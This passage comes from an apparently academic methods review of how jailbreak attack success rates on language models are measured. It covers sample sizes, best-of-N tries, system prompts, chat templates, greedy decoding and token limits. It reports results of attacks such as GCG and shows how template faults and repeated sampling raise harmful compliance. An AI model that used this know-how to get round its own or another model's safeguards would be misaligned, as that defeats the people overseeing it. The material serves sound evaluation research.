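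The number of answers allowed per prompt can also change which method looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attack methods on 50 prompts with the model Vicuna-7B. When the first method could use up to 25 answers per prompt and the second used only one, the first led by 32 percentage points. When both could use at most five, the first trailed by 50 points. They also changed how the first method arranged its searches, so the number of answers may not fully explain the reversal. They don't claim statistical significance, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to chance, even with 50 prompts.

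Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found another reversal with an equal number of tries on each side. Against GPT-4.1-mini on HarmBench, one attack method was behind at one try and ahead at 15. They model the variation in $p$ across prompts with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1. For large $N$, this gives

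$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - C\,N^{-a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ come from the fitted curve. A small $a$ means that many prompts have a success probability close to zero, so the ASR grows slowly. Using 100 tries per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (These figures are from the abstract; the introduction gives 1.25 for their method.)

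This could save a lot of computation, but the formula always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows, because under a Beta distribution no prompt has a probability of exactly zero. It would therefore be wrong for model B, which can never exceed 50%. Extrapolating from 100 tries to 1,000 seems reasonable if the curve fits well, but going to a million would be much riskier.

### How much a small sample can tell

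Even when two scores estimate the same quantity, each depends on which prompts are in the dataset. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that carries out 75 of 150 harmful requests. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/150}$, or 4.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Common safety datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40.

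A comparison between two models includes the sampling error of both. If each has a rate near 50% on its own set of 150 prompts, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 4.1 = 5.8$ points. The observed gap then has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The true difference has to be about 16 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

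Running both models on the same prompts can make their scores much easier to compare. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference between the models on each prompt, then the standard error of those differences. In the invented results below, model A carries out 75 of 150 requests and model B carries out 60, but the number of requests that both carry out varies.

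| | Models mostly agree | Results are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry out the request | 55 | 30 |
| Only A does | 20 | 45 |
| Only B does | 5 | 30 |
| Neither does | 70 | 45 |
| Difference in ASR | 10 points | 10 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 3.7 to 16.3 | −1.2 to 21.2 |

When the models mostly agree, the evidence that A is less safe is fairly strong. When their results are unrelated, pairing doesn't narrow the interval, which includes zero. A reader needs the models' results on each prompt to tell these cases apart, which is another reason for a harness to save them.

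Collecting several answers per prompt and averaging them reduces the error further. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the smallest significant difference between typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. It was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Safety prompts may not show the same gains. Averaging ten answers gives a more precise estimate of the one-try rate, whereas taking the best of ten measures a different quantity.

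Beyer and colleagues applied a significance test to a published claim that OpenAI's o1 was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They estimated the counts by measuring a chart. On StrongREJECT, o1 responded correctly to 274 of 313 prompts and Claude to 247, a significant difference ($p \approx 0.004$). On XSTest, o1 responded correctly to 232 of 250 prompts and Claude to 222, but the difference was not significant ($p \approx 0.12$). The public data alone didn't support the claim, although Beyer and colleagues accept it because the original study also used larger internal datasets.

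A paired test needs both models' results on each prompt, and only totals were available. If o1 alone had been right on 12 XSTest prompts and Claude alone on 2, a paired test would have given $p \approx 0.01$. If the models had disagreed on more prompts, the same ten-prompt gap could easily be due to chance.

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and Miller shows that allowing for this grouping makes the standard error about three times as large. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in AdvBench and XSTest as highly repetitive, so safety scores may need a similar correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

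Small datasets are still useful for detecting large effects. If one model carries out 5 of 50 requests and another carries out 45, the difference is clear without testing 1,000 prompts. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that some attack methods need hundreds of thousands of model queries per prompt, so running them on large datasets takes a lot of compute.

For reproducibility, it matters whether a score is meant to estimate performance on a population of prompts or on one fixed list. Wang points out that if people care only about the particular questions in a test, the choice of questions adds no error. A researcher who reruns the same 150 prompts under greedy decoding should therefore get close to the original 50%. A result of 42% would lie inside Beyer and colleagues' interval, but the choice of prompts couldn't explain the difference, because the prompts didn't change.

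### Identical settings or recommended settings

Evaluators disagree about whether a fair comparison gives every model the same settings or runs each model as its developer recommends. Supporters of identical settings argue that, as in any controlled experiment, if only the model changes, differences in the results must come from the model. Identical settings also stop evaluators from choosing settings that favour one model. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requests greedy decoding from every model for this reason.

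Evaluators often can't use identical settings for every model. Of the 205 models in that study's catalogue, 33 offer no control over temperature, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward. Some of these models reject the setting, and others accept it but ignore it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) sensibly fixes the interface, interaction budget and scoring, and reports the differences that remain.

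The same setting can also affect models differently. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets the temperature to 0.3 for five models but warns that they may not be equally sensitive to it. 512 tokens can also hold more text for one model than for another.

Greedy decoding can also change the quantity being measured, so Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being correct is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0, where it always picks the likelier answer. The temperature 0 score is more repeatable, but it describes a different configuration.

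The best argument for recommended settings is that they are closer to how people use the models. *From Charts to Code* (2025) follows official documentation where possible so that the test represents intended use. *AIDABench* (2026) uses each provider's recommended temperature to avoid arbitrary choices by the evaluators. Both papers test capabilities, but for safety tests, Beyer and colleagues also favour following developers' instructions on system prompts. But here too, developers have an interest in looking safe, and anyone running downloaded weights can leave out the recommended prompt.

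Suppose model A has an attack success rate of 30% without a system prompt and 10% with the one its developer recommends. Model B scores 20%, and its developer recommends no prompt. B is safer by 10 points when neither model has a system prompt, but A is safer by 10 points when each runs in its recommended configuration. Both results can be correct. A researcher can use the first to compare the models under identical settings, and a customer can use the second to see which model is safer as supplied.

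Chouldechova and colleagues' framework allows either comparison. They argue that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French but one shared definition of toxic speech. Running the same benchmark on two versions of a model can mislead if the developer trained the newer version on the test questions. By the same logic, "the attack success rate under the developer's recommended settings" can be a coherent definition even though the settings differ between models.

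Neither approach covers an attacker who can choose the settings. For that case, evaluators can test several configurations and report the highest ASR. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defends this figure as a measure of the strongest single configuration, but notes that different configurations may succeed on different prompts. If two configurations each elicit harmful answers to 20 of 100 prompts, with no overlap, the highest ASR is 20%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 40%. Evaluators must also test each model with the same number of configurations, because each extra one can raise the highest ASR.

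## Experiments on system prompts and chat templates

A model receives each test prompt along with the system prompt, if there is one, and the markers from the chat template. Several studies have changed this surrounding text while keeping the model's weights and the test prompts the same, and in some of them the attack success rate changed by 30 percentage points or more.

### One attack on one model, six ways

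Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the automated prompt search mentioned earlier, against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first 100 HarmBench prompts. For each one, they tested the attack prompts that the search produced over 250 steps and counted a success if any worked. Their scores are therefore best-of-$k$ scores, which are much higher than one try would give.

| Chat template | Token filter | Number format of the weights | ASR |
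|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Strict | BF16 (16 bits) | 0.77 |
| Hugging Face | Strict | BF16 | 0.85 |
| Meta | nanoGCG | BF16 | 0.78 |
| Meta | Allows non-ASCII characters | BF16 | 0.73 |
| Meta | Strict | int8 (8 bits) | 0.71 |
| No system message | Strict | BF16 | 0.47 |

The token filter discards candidate prompts that a user could never produce by typing. A public version of the attack, nanoGCG, has a looser filter. Beyer and colleagues consider every row a best-effort set-up that a researcher might plausibly choose.

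The largest gap comes from the system message. Removing it lowered the ASR from 77% in the reference run (first row) to 47%. This made the model look much safer, which may be surprising because system prompts often ask for caution. The paper's appendix cites the row as a reason to follow developers' instructions, but doesn't explain the result.

The paper describes the int8 model's ASR as 14% lower, but that figure compares 71% with the 85% in the Hugging Face row, where the template is different too. The gap is 6 points when the int8 model is compared with the reference run, which differs only in number format. According to the text, the Hugging Face run used the filter from the official GCG code, but the table lists the strict one. This discrepancy probably matters little, since changing only the filter under Meta's template moved the ASR from 77% to 78%.

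With 100 prompts, the smaller gaps are hard to interpret. If each row came from a separate sample, a standard test would give $p \approx 0.15$ for the 8 points between the two templates and $p \approx 0.33$ for the 6 points from int8. The rows in fact share their prompts, but GCG makes random choices as it searches, and the table doesn't show how much a repeat run would differ. The 30-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) reports such results more usefully, listing the system-level safety prompt, the template and a p-value next to each ASR.

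### Template faults that produce no error message

A harness with a faulty chat template usually still runs. The model writes fluent answers, the judge labels them, and the final percentage looks normal.

One possible fault is a missing control token, such as the marker for the end of the user's turn. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the template on purpose. They tested three small models on 1,600 prompts that another model wrote from 320 HarmBench behaviours. The table shows the ASR in percent.

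| What the model received | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.18 | 11.56 | 17.69 |
| Template without sequence and turn boundaries | 16.38 | 15.69 | 32.44 |
| Template without user and assistant markers | 22.31 | 17.81 | 48.75 |
| Plain text with "Instruction" and "Response" headings | 35.44 | 17.75 | 33.94 |
| The request alone | 35.69 | 14.50 | 32.13 |

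Every change to the template raised every model's attack success rate, probably because the models learned to refuse in conversations with the template's markers, and this training carries over only partly to text without them. Removing more of the template didn't always raise the rate further. Qwen's rate was higher without the user and assistant markers than with no template at all.

The models also differ in how much they depend on the template. Llama and Gemma look about equally safe with the full template, with ASRs of 12.18% and 11.56%, but Llama's ASR is 21 points higher than Gemma's with the request alone. A harness with broken templates could therefore report a large difference between two models that score almost the same with correct ones.

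Misplaced whitespace is harder to spot. Llama 2 starts each answer with a token that stands for a space, and the software that converts tokens back into text usually removes it. GCG searches for prompts that make the model begin its answer with a particular phrase. The tokenizer doesn't add the space to that phrase automatically, even with the correct template. If the harness doesn't add it either, the search works towards an opening the model hardly ever produces. Beyer and colleagues ran the attack on Llama-2-7B both ways, again on 100 HarmBench prompts. After 250 steps, the ASR was 91% with the space and 63% without it.

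So template errors can bias a safety score in either direction. Missing markers made the small models look less safe, while the missing space weakened the attack and made Llama 2 look safer.

*AdversariaLLM* reports that correcting the whitespace, end-of-turn tokens and token filter together raised the measured ASR by up to 28%. The comparison used GCG to attack Llama-2-7B on HarmBench's non-copyright requests, with the weights, dataset and attack algorithm held constant.

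The filter probably contributed little to this increase. Across 3,000 runs, the corrected filter rejected slightly more candidate prompts than nanoGCG's (56.4% versus 54.7%), which gives the search fewer options. The whitespace correction is a more likely cause, because it alone made a 28-point difference in the experiment by Beyer and colleagues. Tim Beyer worked on both papers, so their results shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

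The dates inserted by chat templates cause no error message either. *AdversariaLLM* lists them as one reason a rerun can give slightly different results, but does not estimate their effect on ASR. An evaluator can avoid the problem by passing the template a fixed date and recording it.

None of these faults stops the run, so someone has to look at the text the model receives. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing the model's answers with the attack's target phrase token by token, because whitespace isn't visible in the readable text. For an ordinary refusal test, printing one complete prompt per model, with all its markers, would catch most missing tokens and unexpected dates.

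### Refusing more, or telling requests apart

A new system prompt can lower the ASR by making the model better at recognising harmful requests or by making it refuse more requests of every kind. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates these effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying yes-or-no decisions.

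They wrote 72 system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Some prompts were vague, some gave explicit rules, and some also covered doubtful cases. Ten models with downloadable weights received the same 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received much smaller samples.

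Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and $F$ the share of safe ones. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The two measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower $c$ means that the model refuses both kinds more readily.

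The prompts had a much larger and more consistent effect on $c$. The average $c$ was 0.553 under prompts that prioritized answering and 0.302 under those that prioritized refusing, and it shifted in the same direction for all 13 models. More detailed prompts also made models more likely to refuse, with $c$ falling from 0.506 with vague instructions to 0.363 with explicit rules and a fallback. The change in $d'$, from 2.36 to 2.41, was small and not statistically significant.

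For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, the two average values of $c$ correspond to these refusal rates:

| Priority in the system prompt | $c$ | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 0.553 | 74% | 4% |
| Refusing | 0.302 | 82% | 7% |

A test with only harmful requests would show that the second prompt made the model safer. This is true in the sense that the model refuses more harmful requests, but it is no better at telling them apart from harmless ones. Developers may still want the second prompt if harmful answers are worse for them than unnecessary refusals.

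System prompts had some effect on $d'$. It averaged 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on sufficient evidence, but the direction of such differences varied between models. Differences between models were far larger, with $d'$ ranging from 0.98 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Those scores don't reliably rank the models, because the commercial models' scores come from only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each and $d'$ depends on how hard the requests are. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, of which only eight were unsafe, the prompts again affected $c$ more than $d'$. This result supports the main finding but is weak evidence about which commercial model is best.

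The labels also have weaknesses. The first-stage judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was given only the answers, and a human rater agreed with the final label on 72 of 105 answers. The rater agreed on 18 of 21 refusals, but on only 5 of 27 answers that declined the harmful part and offered a safe alternative. The analysis also counts clarifying questions and safe alternatives as non-refusals, so the 26% non-refusal rate for unsafe requests in the first row isn't an ASR of 26%.

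### One system prompt for both rates

Because a system prompt can move both kinds of refusal together, a harness has to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal under the same one. Invented numbers show the risk for the kind of model that *AdversariaLLM* warns about, trained under one system message and tested under another:

| | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
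| System message A, used in training | 5% | 30% |
| System message B | 25% | 5% |
| Harmful requests tested under A, harmless ones under B | 5% | 5% |

The last row describes a model that is both safe and helpful, but no user could get that combination, because the model can't run under both messages at once. Such a row can appear without anyone cheating if two datasets have different default prompts, as in the earlier registry example. The refusal rates derived from Gupta and Tanwisuth give a milder version of the same problem. Combining the 82% from one row with the 4% from the other describes a better model than either prompt produced.

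Real studies also train and test models with different prompts. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the training prompt instructs the model to decide whether a request is safe before answering, and lists what to refuse. The plain-chat test omits the system message. This is a sensible way to check whether the model still refuses without the reminder, if harmless requests are also tested without it.

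Budathoki and colleagues measured a mismatch between training and testing in the chat template. They trained small models to imitate larger ones on ordinary, harmless instructions, a process called knowledge distillation. One version of each model saw the training examples in its chat template, and the other saw the same examples as plain text. These are the HarmBench results for Gemma-2-2B, in percent:

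| | Tested with the chat template | Tested with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.56 | 17.75 |
| Trained with the chat template | 19.56 | 27.56 |
| Trained with plain text | 14.25 | 34.81 |

The version trained on plain text looks safer than the other in the chat template, but less safe in plain text. They made six such comparisons, with three models and two benchmarks, and the order reversed in two. They suggest training on plain text and deploying with the chat template if safety is the main concern. That may be good advice for a company that controls the template, but anyone who downloads the weights can send the model plain text.

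A stricter system prompt can also affect the two rates unevenly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested three models on harmful requests split into pieces that the model had to combine. Adding an instruction to consider the combined harm to the system prompt improved safety for all three. Its effect on 100 harmless, sensitive-looking requests varied between models, so an evaluator can't assume that one model's result will hold for another.

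### Testing with or without a system prompt

Evaluators who test without a system prompt see how a model behaves without a reminder to be careful. This matters for hosted models as well as downloaded ones, because developers who use a model through an API often write their own prompt. Tests without a system prompt are also easier to repeat, since a company can keep its prompt secret or change it without notice.

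However, testing without a system message doesn't necessarily show the worst case. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same attack had an ASR of 47% without a system message and 77% with one. An evaluator who ran only the first test would have underestimated the worst-case ASR by at least 30 percentage points.

"No system prompt" can also mean different things. The Qwen2.5 template that Budathoki and colleagues print contains a system message telling the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) labels a condition "no safety prompt" rather than "no system prompt" because the software added a short directive to Qwen's system message even when the researchers left the prompt empty. *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology prompts, requires the system field to be absent from the request, because an empty message is a different input.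 If a template fills in a default only when the field is absent, omitting the field and sending an empty message would give the model different instructions.

The argument for testing with the deployed system prompt is that the prompt may protect users in ways a test without it would miss. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a model before and after safety fine-tuning, each time with no system prompt, a generic assistant prompt and a custom safety prompt. The safety prompt reduced harmful compliance even before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model's over-refusal rate on XSTest ranged from 3.6% to 9.2% depending on the prompt.

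Many products add more to a model than a system prompt. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used 60,112 scored answers to compare direct access to six models with access through scaffolds, which are programs that split up a task or let the model work in several steps. A scaffold that divides a task into parts and combines the results lowered scores on tests of truthfulness and social bias but improved them on XSTest and OR-Bench. Another, which has the model alternate between reasoning and actions, reduced the odds of a safe answer by about 4% (95% interval 1% to 8%). A test that uses the right system prompt but no scaffold can therefore miss part of how a product behaves.

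Testing the deployed configuration gives a result for only one product at one time, and somebody has to repeat the test if the company edits the prompt. Results from artificial prompts may not apply to deployed products. Gupta and Tanwisuth note that each of their prompts isolates one priority, while real prompts combine many rules with the conversation history and outside documents.

Developers don't always recommend a system prompt. Beyer and colleagues followed Meta's advice in running Llama 2 without one and Llama 3.1 with one. For a model with downloadable weights, it makes sense to test with and without a system prompt and publish both results, since the gap shows how much the model's safety depends on text that a user can delete. For a hosted chatbot whose users can't change the prompt, testing the deployed version matters more.

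Running a whole benchmark under several system prompts can be expensive. *RefusalBench* uses one neutral system prompt for the full benchmark and tests four alternatives on a sample of 36 requests. The alternatives include having no prompt at all and an instruction to refuse when in doubt. The sample leaves out two topics expected to produce almost no variation in refusals. This makes sense for finding out whether the prompt affects refusals, but the average change will probably be larger in the sample than in the full benchmark.

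## Experiments on greedy decoding, sampling and token limits

Once the prompt text is fixed, the answer still depends on how the software chooses each token and how many tokens the model may generate. Evaluators disagree about how tokens should be chosen. The token limit used to be mostly a matter of cost, but many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning first, so a limit that suited older models can cut them off before they answer.

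### The case for greedy decoding, and the objections

Mazeika and colleagues chose greedy decoding for HarmBench "to improve evaluation efficiency", following earlier work. A greedy test needs only one answer per prompt, because a second would in principle be identical. This saves a lot of computation in a comparison as large as HarmBench's. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark and leaderboard built around 100 harmful requests, also set the temperature to 0 by default, in their case for reproducibility. Without random draws, a researcher who gets a different score can look for the cause in the code, the template or the judge. (Some variation remains even at temperature 0, for reasons covered in a later section.)

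The trouble is that people who use chatbots mostly get sampled answers. Suppose the first word of an answer settles whether a model refuses, and the model gives the refusing word a probability of 0.7 and the complying word 0.3. A temperature of $T$ changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

For this prompt, the chance of a harmful answer depends on the temperature as follows:

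| Temperature | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% |
| 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 23% |
| 1.0 | 30% |

A greedy test records only a refusal, even though the model would comply nearly a third of the time at temperature 1. If the probabilities of refusing and complying were swapped, the test would record a harmful answer, even though the model would refuse 30% of the time. These errors partly cancel over a whole dataset, which may be why the one-try rate of Llama 2 13B barely changed at most temperatures in the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. But when a model usually refuses, there are many more prompts where greedy decoding hides possible compliance than prompts where it hides possible refusal, so it will probably make the model look safer than it is.

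Beyer and colleagues call greedy decoding the dominant set-up in this field and object to it mainly because it doesn't match how people use chatbots. They add that an attack prompt found under greedy decoding may fail against sampled answers, so the bias can favour either the attacker or the defender. Averaging several answers is a standard way to reduce noise, but greedy decoding rules it out because the answers are all the same. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers under realistic settings and judging each one separately.

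Nguyen and colleagues tested how much sampling a single answer per request can understate the attack success rate. They sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software. In their main benchmark, which used the same temperature, the attack success rate on these requests was 0% under both a phrase list and a prompted Qwen3 judge. With 100 answers per request, it rose to 100% under the phrase list and 50% under the judge.

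The 100% figure means little because the answers included incoherent and unrelated text, which contains no refusal phrases. The 50% figure should also be read with caution because, as Beyer and colleagues point out, each extra answer gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless text by mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless answers would flag at least one answer in 100 for about half of the requests, even if every answer were harmless. A result of 0 out of 50 in the main benchmark can't rule out such a small error rate. The experiment would be more convincing if people had read the flagged answers.

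*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives a clearer example, but only one. Human raters labelled the greedy answer to a harmful prompt as safe and several sampled answers to the same prompt as harmful. The researchers picked this prompt because its greedy answer was safe, so the example shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Sampling can also miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that many safety tests draw one answer per prompt and argues that even the hundreds drawn in some studies are probably too few. By a standard rule of thumb, if none of $n$ independent answers is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$. After 300 clean answers, the rate could still be 1%, and a service that received the same request 10,000 times could give 100 harmful answers.

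### Larsen's 70,080 answers

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes. He tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, after removing near-duplicates. Each model answered every request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds, which gave 20 answers per request from each model and 70,080 in total. He used no system prompt and limited answers to 512 tokens.

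A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen summarises the labels for each prompt with a Safety Stability Index (SSI):

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of answers with label $c$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The SSI is 1 if all 20 answers get the same label, and about a third if the three labels are equally common. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliant ones, so its SSI was 9/20, or 0.45. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8.

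The table shows the share of prompts with at least one change of label, as judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Model | All 20 configurations | Five seeds at temperature 0 | Five seeds at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Every model was less stable at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. The first column isn't directly comparable with the other two, because 20 answers have more chances to differ than five. With 100 answers per prompt, the percentages would be higher still.

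Many of the changes were between refusals and partial answers, which might not show up in a test with only two labels. The average share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial answers with compliant ones, and to 11.4% when he merged them with refusals.

For Llama 3.1 8B, he also measured how often a few answers were enough to reproduce the majority label of all five answers at the same temperature:

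| Temperature | One answer per prompt | Three answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen concludes that one answer is enough under greedy decoding, and that evaluators need more as the temperature rises. His figures somewhat overstate how reliable a small number of answers is, because the five answers that define the correct label include the ones being checked.

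The 98.7% means that one greedy answer nearly always gets the same label as other greedy answers. It doesn't answer Beyer and colleagues' objection to greedy decoding, because it doesn't measure how well a greedy answer predicts what the model does at temperature 1, the setting at which people may use it.

Nor does agreement with a majority label tell evaluators much about risk. A prompt with four refusals and one harmful answer has "refusal" as its majority label, and a single answer that matches this label has missed the harmful one. The same problem affects *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which samples answers at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 and settles the harmfulness rating by majority vote. If each of three independent answers has a 10% chance of being harmful, the three usual ways of combining them give very different results:

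| Rule | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the answers | 10% |
| At least one harmful answer | 27% |
| Majority of answers harmful | 3% |

Because the model's behaviour varies here, majority voting removes most of the harmful answers from the count. Voting removes noise when the behaviour is fixed but its label is uncertain.

### How much of the instability matters

Larsen's warning that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model holds for individual prompts, but a benchmark's overall score varies much less, because some prompts change from refusal to compliance while others change the other way. Suppose 200 of the 876 prompts, about as many as changed label for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, each had an even chance of refusal or compliance. The standard deviation of the attack success rate between runs would be $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25}/876$,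 or 0.8 percentage points. On 100 prompts with the same share of such prompts, it would be about 2.4 points. Both figures are probably too high, since most prompts that change label still get the same label in a large majority of runs.

Copyright requests made up about 100 of the roughly 125 unstable prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as copyright-related, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The breakdown isn't exact, because Larsen assigned categories by keyword search, and the published figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation already add up to 132. A judge that looks for refusals can misclassify responses to copyright requests, because a model can agree to quote a song and then write something else. HarmBench scores these requests with a separate program that checks whether the model reproduced the protected text. A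 benchmark without copyright requests would probably look much more stable than Larsen's.

Some of the label changes came from the Claude judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for all five seeds on 643 prompts, and the judge labelled the five copies inconsistently for only one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text on 154 prompts, and the judge was inconsistent on nine. Larsen rightly treats those nine as a lower bound on how many of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature 0 came from the judge. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81, although prompts that get identical answers may not be typical.

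The study has other limits. It has one author, no person checked the labels, and the results may not carry over to models much larger than 12 billion parameters. When Larsen kept only the answers on which two judge models agreed, 17.5% of prompts still changed label for the two models he could check, down from 26.8%. The instability therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain.

Larsen also estimates how many tries a persistent user would need to get a compliant answer. Among the 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one compliant answer, the median expected number was two. These combinations are only 13% of the total, and a sample of 20 answers will usually miss a prompt that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, so the typical vulnerable prompt probably takes more than two tries to exploit.

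Larsen mostly criticises tests with a single answer per prompt, while Beyer and colleagues object to greedy answers. These are separate complaints. A single sampled answer per prompt is unreliable as a label for that prompt, but the average over many prompts is still an unbiased estimate of the one-try rate. With a fixed total of $B$ answers and $k$ answers per prompt, the variance of that average is

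$$\frac{k\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. The variance is smallest when $k = 1$, so an evaluator with plenty of prompts should spend the budget on new ones. Safety datasets are small, however, and evaluators who have used every prompt can still improve the estimate by sampling more answers.

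Greedy decoding is useful for checking whether a code change has altered a result. Sampled answers at the deployed temperature give a better estimate of what users will see. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) adapts HarmBench's procedure in this way. It uses the sampling settings in the configuration file that comes with each model, typically a temperature of 0.6, and draws three answers per test prompt.

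### When the temperature setting does nothing

Some commercial models reject a temperature setting and others ignore it, so evaluators can't choose between greedy decoding and sampling with them. Even for a single model, the outcome can depend on which service handles the request. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, states that a temperature setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a support thread for the coding tool Cursor, staff confirm that requests to the same model through Amazon's Bedrock service failed because Cursor was still sending a temperature.

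The error is better for an evaluator because it can't be overlooked. If the service silently drops the setting, a harness can log "temperature 0" next to a sampled answer, and a later reader will mistake a random draw for a repeatable result.

Some reasoning models accept a temperature of 0 but work badly with it. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) made 1,500 calls to MiniMax M2.5 at temperature 0, and 27 of them returned nothing. The model had repeated the same paragraph of reasoning until it reached the provider's limit of 32,768 or 65,536 tokens. The researchers reran those 27 calls at the developer's recommended temperature of 1.0, and 25 finished. The dataset therefore mixes two temperatures, but the researchers marked the affected answers and checked that excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

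### Where to cut off an answer

Token limits matter because the judge can only score the text it receives. In HarmBench, changing the limit could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under phrase matching. Earlier papers hadn't standardised the limit, so Mazeika and colleagues considered comparisons between them effectively meaningless. They chose 512 tokens so that the success rate would stabilise, and introduced a classifier that is less sensitive to length.

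A shorter token limit can raise or lower the score, depending on the judge. For example, a model asked for a phishing email, a message designed to steal passwords, might spend 180 tokens explaining how such emails usually work, write the email in the next 200, and end with "I'm sorry, but I can't help you send this."

| Judge | Verdict at 150 tokens | Verdict at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list: any answer without a refusal phrase is a success | Success | Failure |
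| Classifier with HarmBench's rules | Failure | Success |
| Three labels: refused, jailbroken or deflected | Deflected | Jailbroken |

The phrase list gives the wrong verdict at both token limits. At 150 tokens, it counts harmless background as a successful attack, and at 512 it counts the response as a refusal because of the late apology, despite the email. The classifier labels both texts correctly, but only the longer one shows what the model did. The three labels come from *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark in African languages and English whose judge labels irrelevant, incomplete and evasive answers "deflected". This separates truncated answers from refusals, but groups them with answers in which the model avoided the question.

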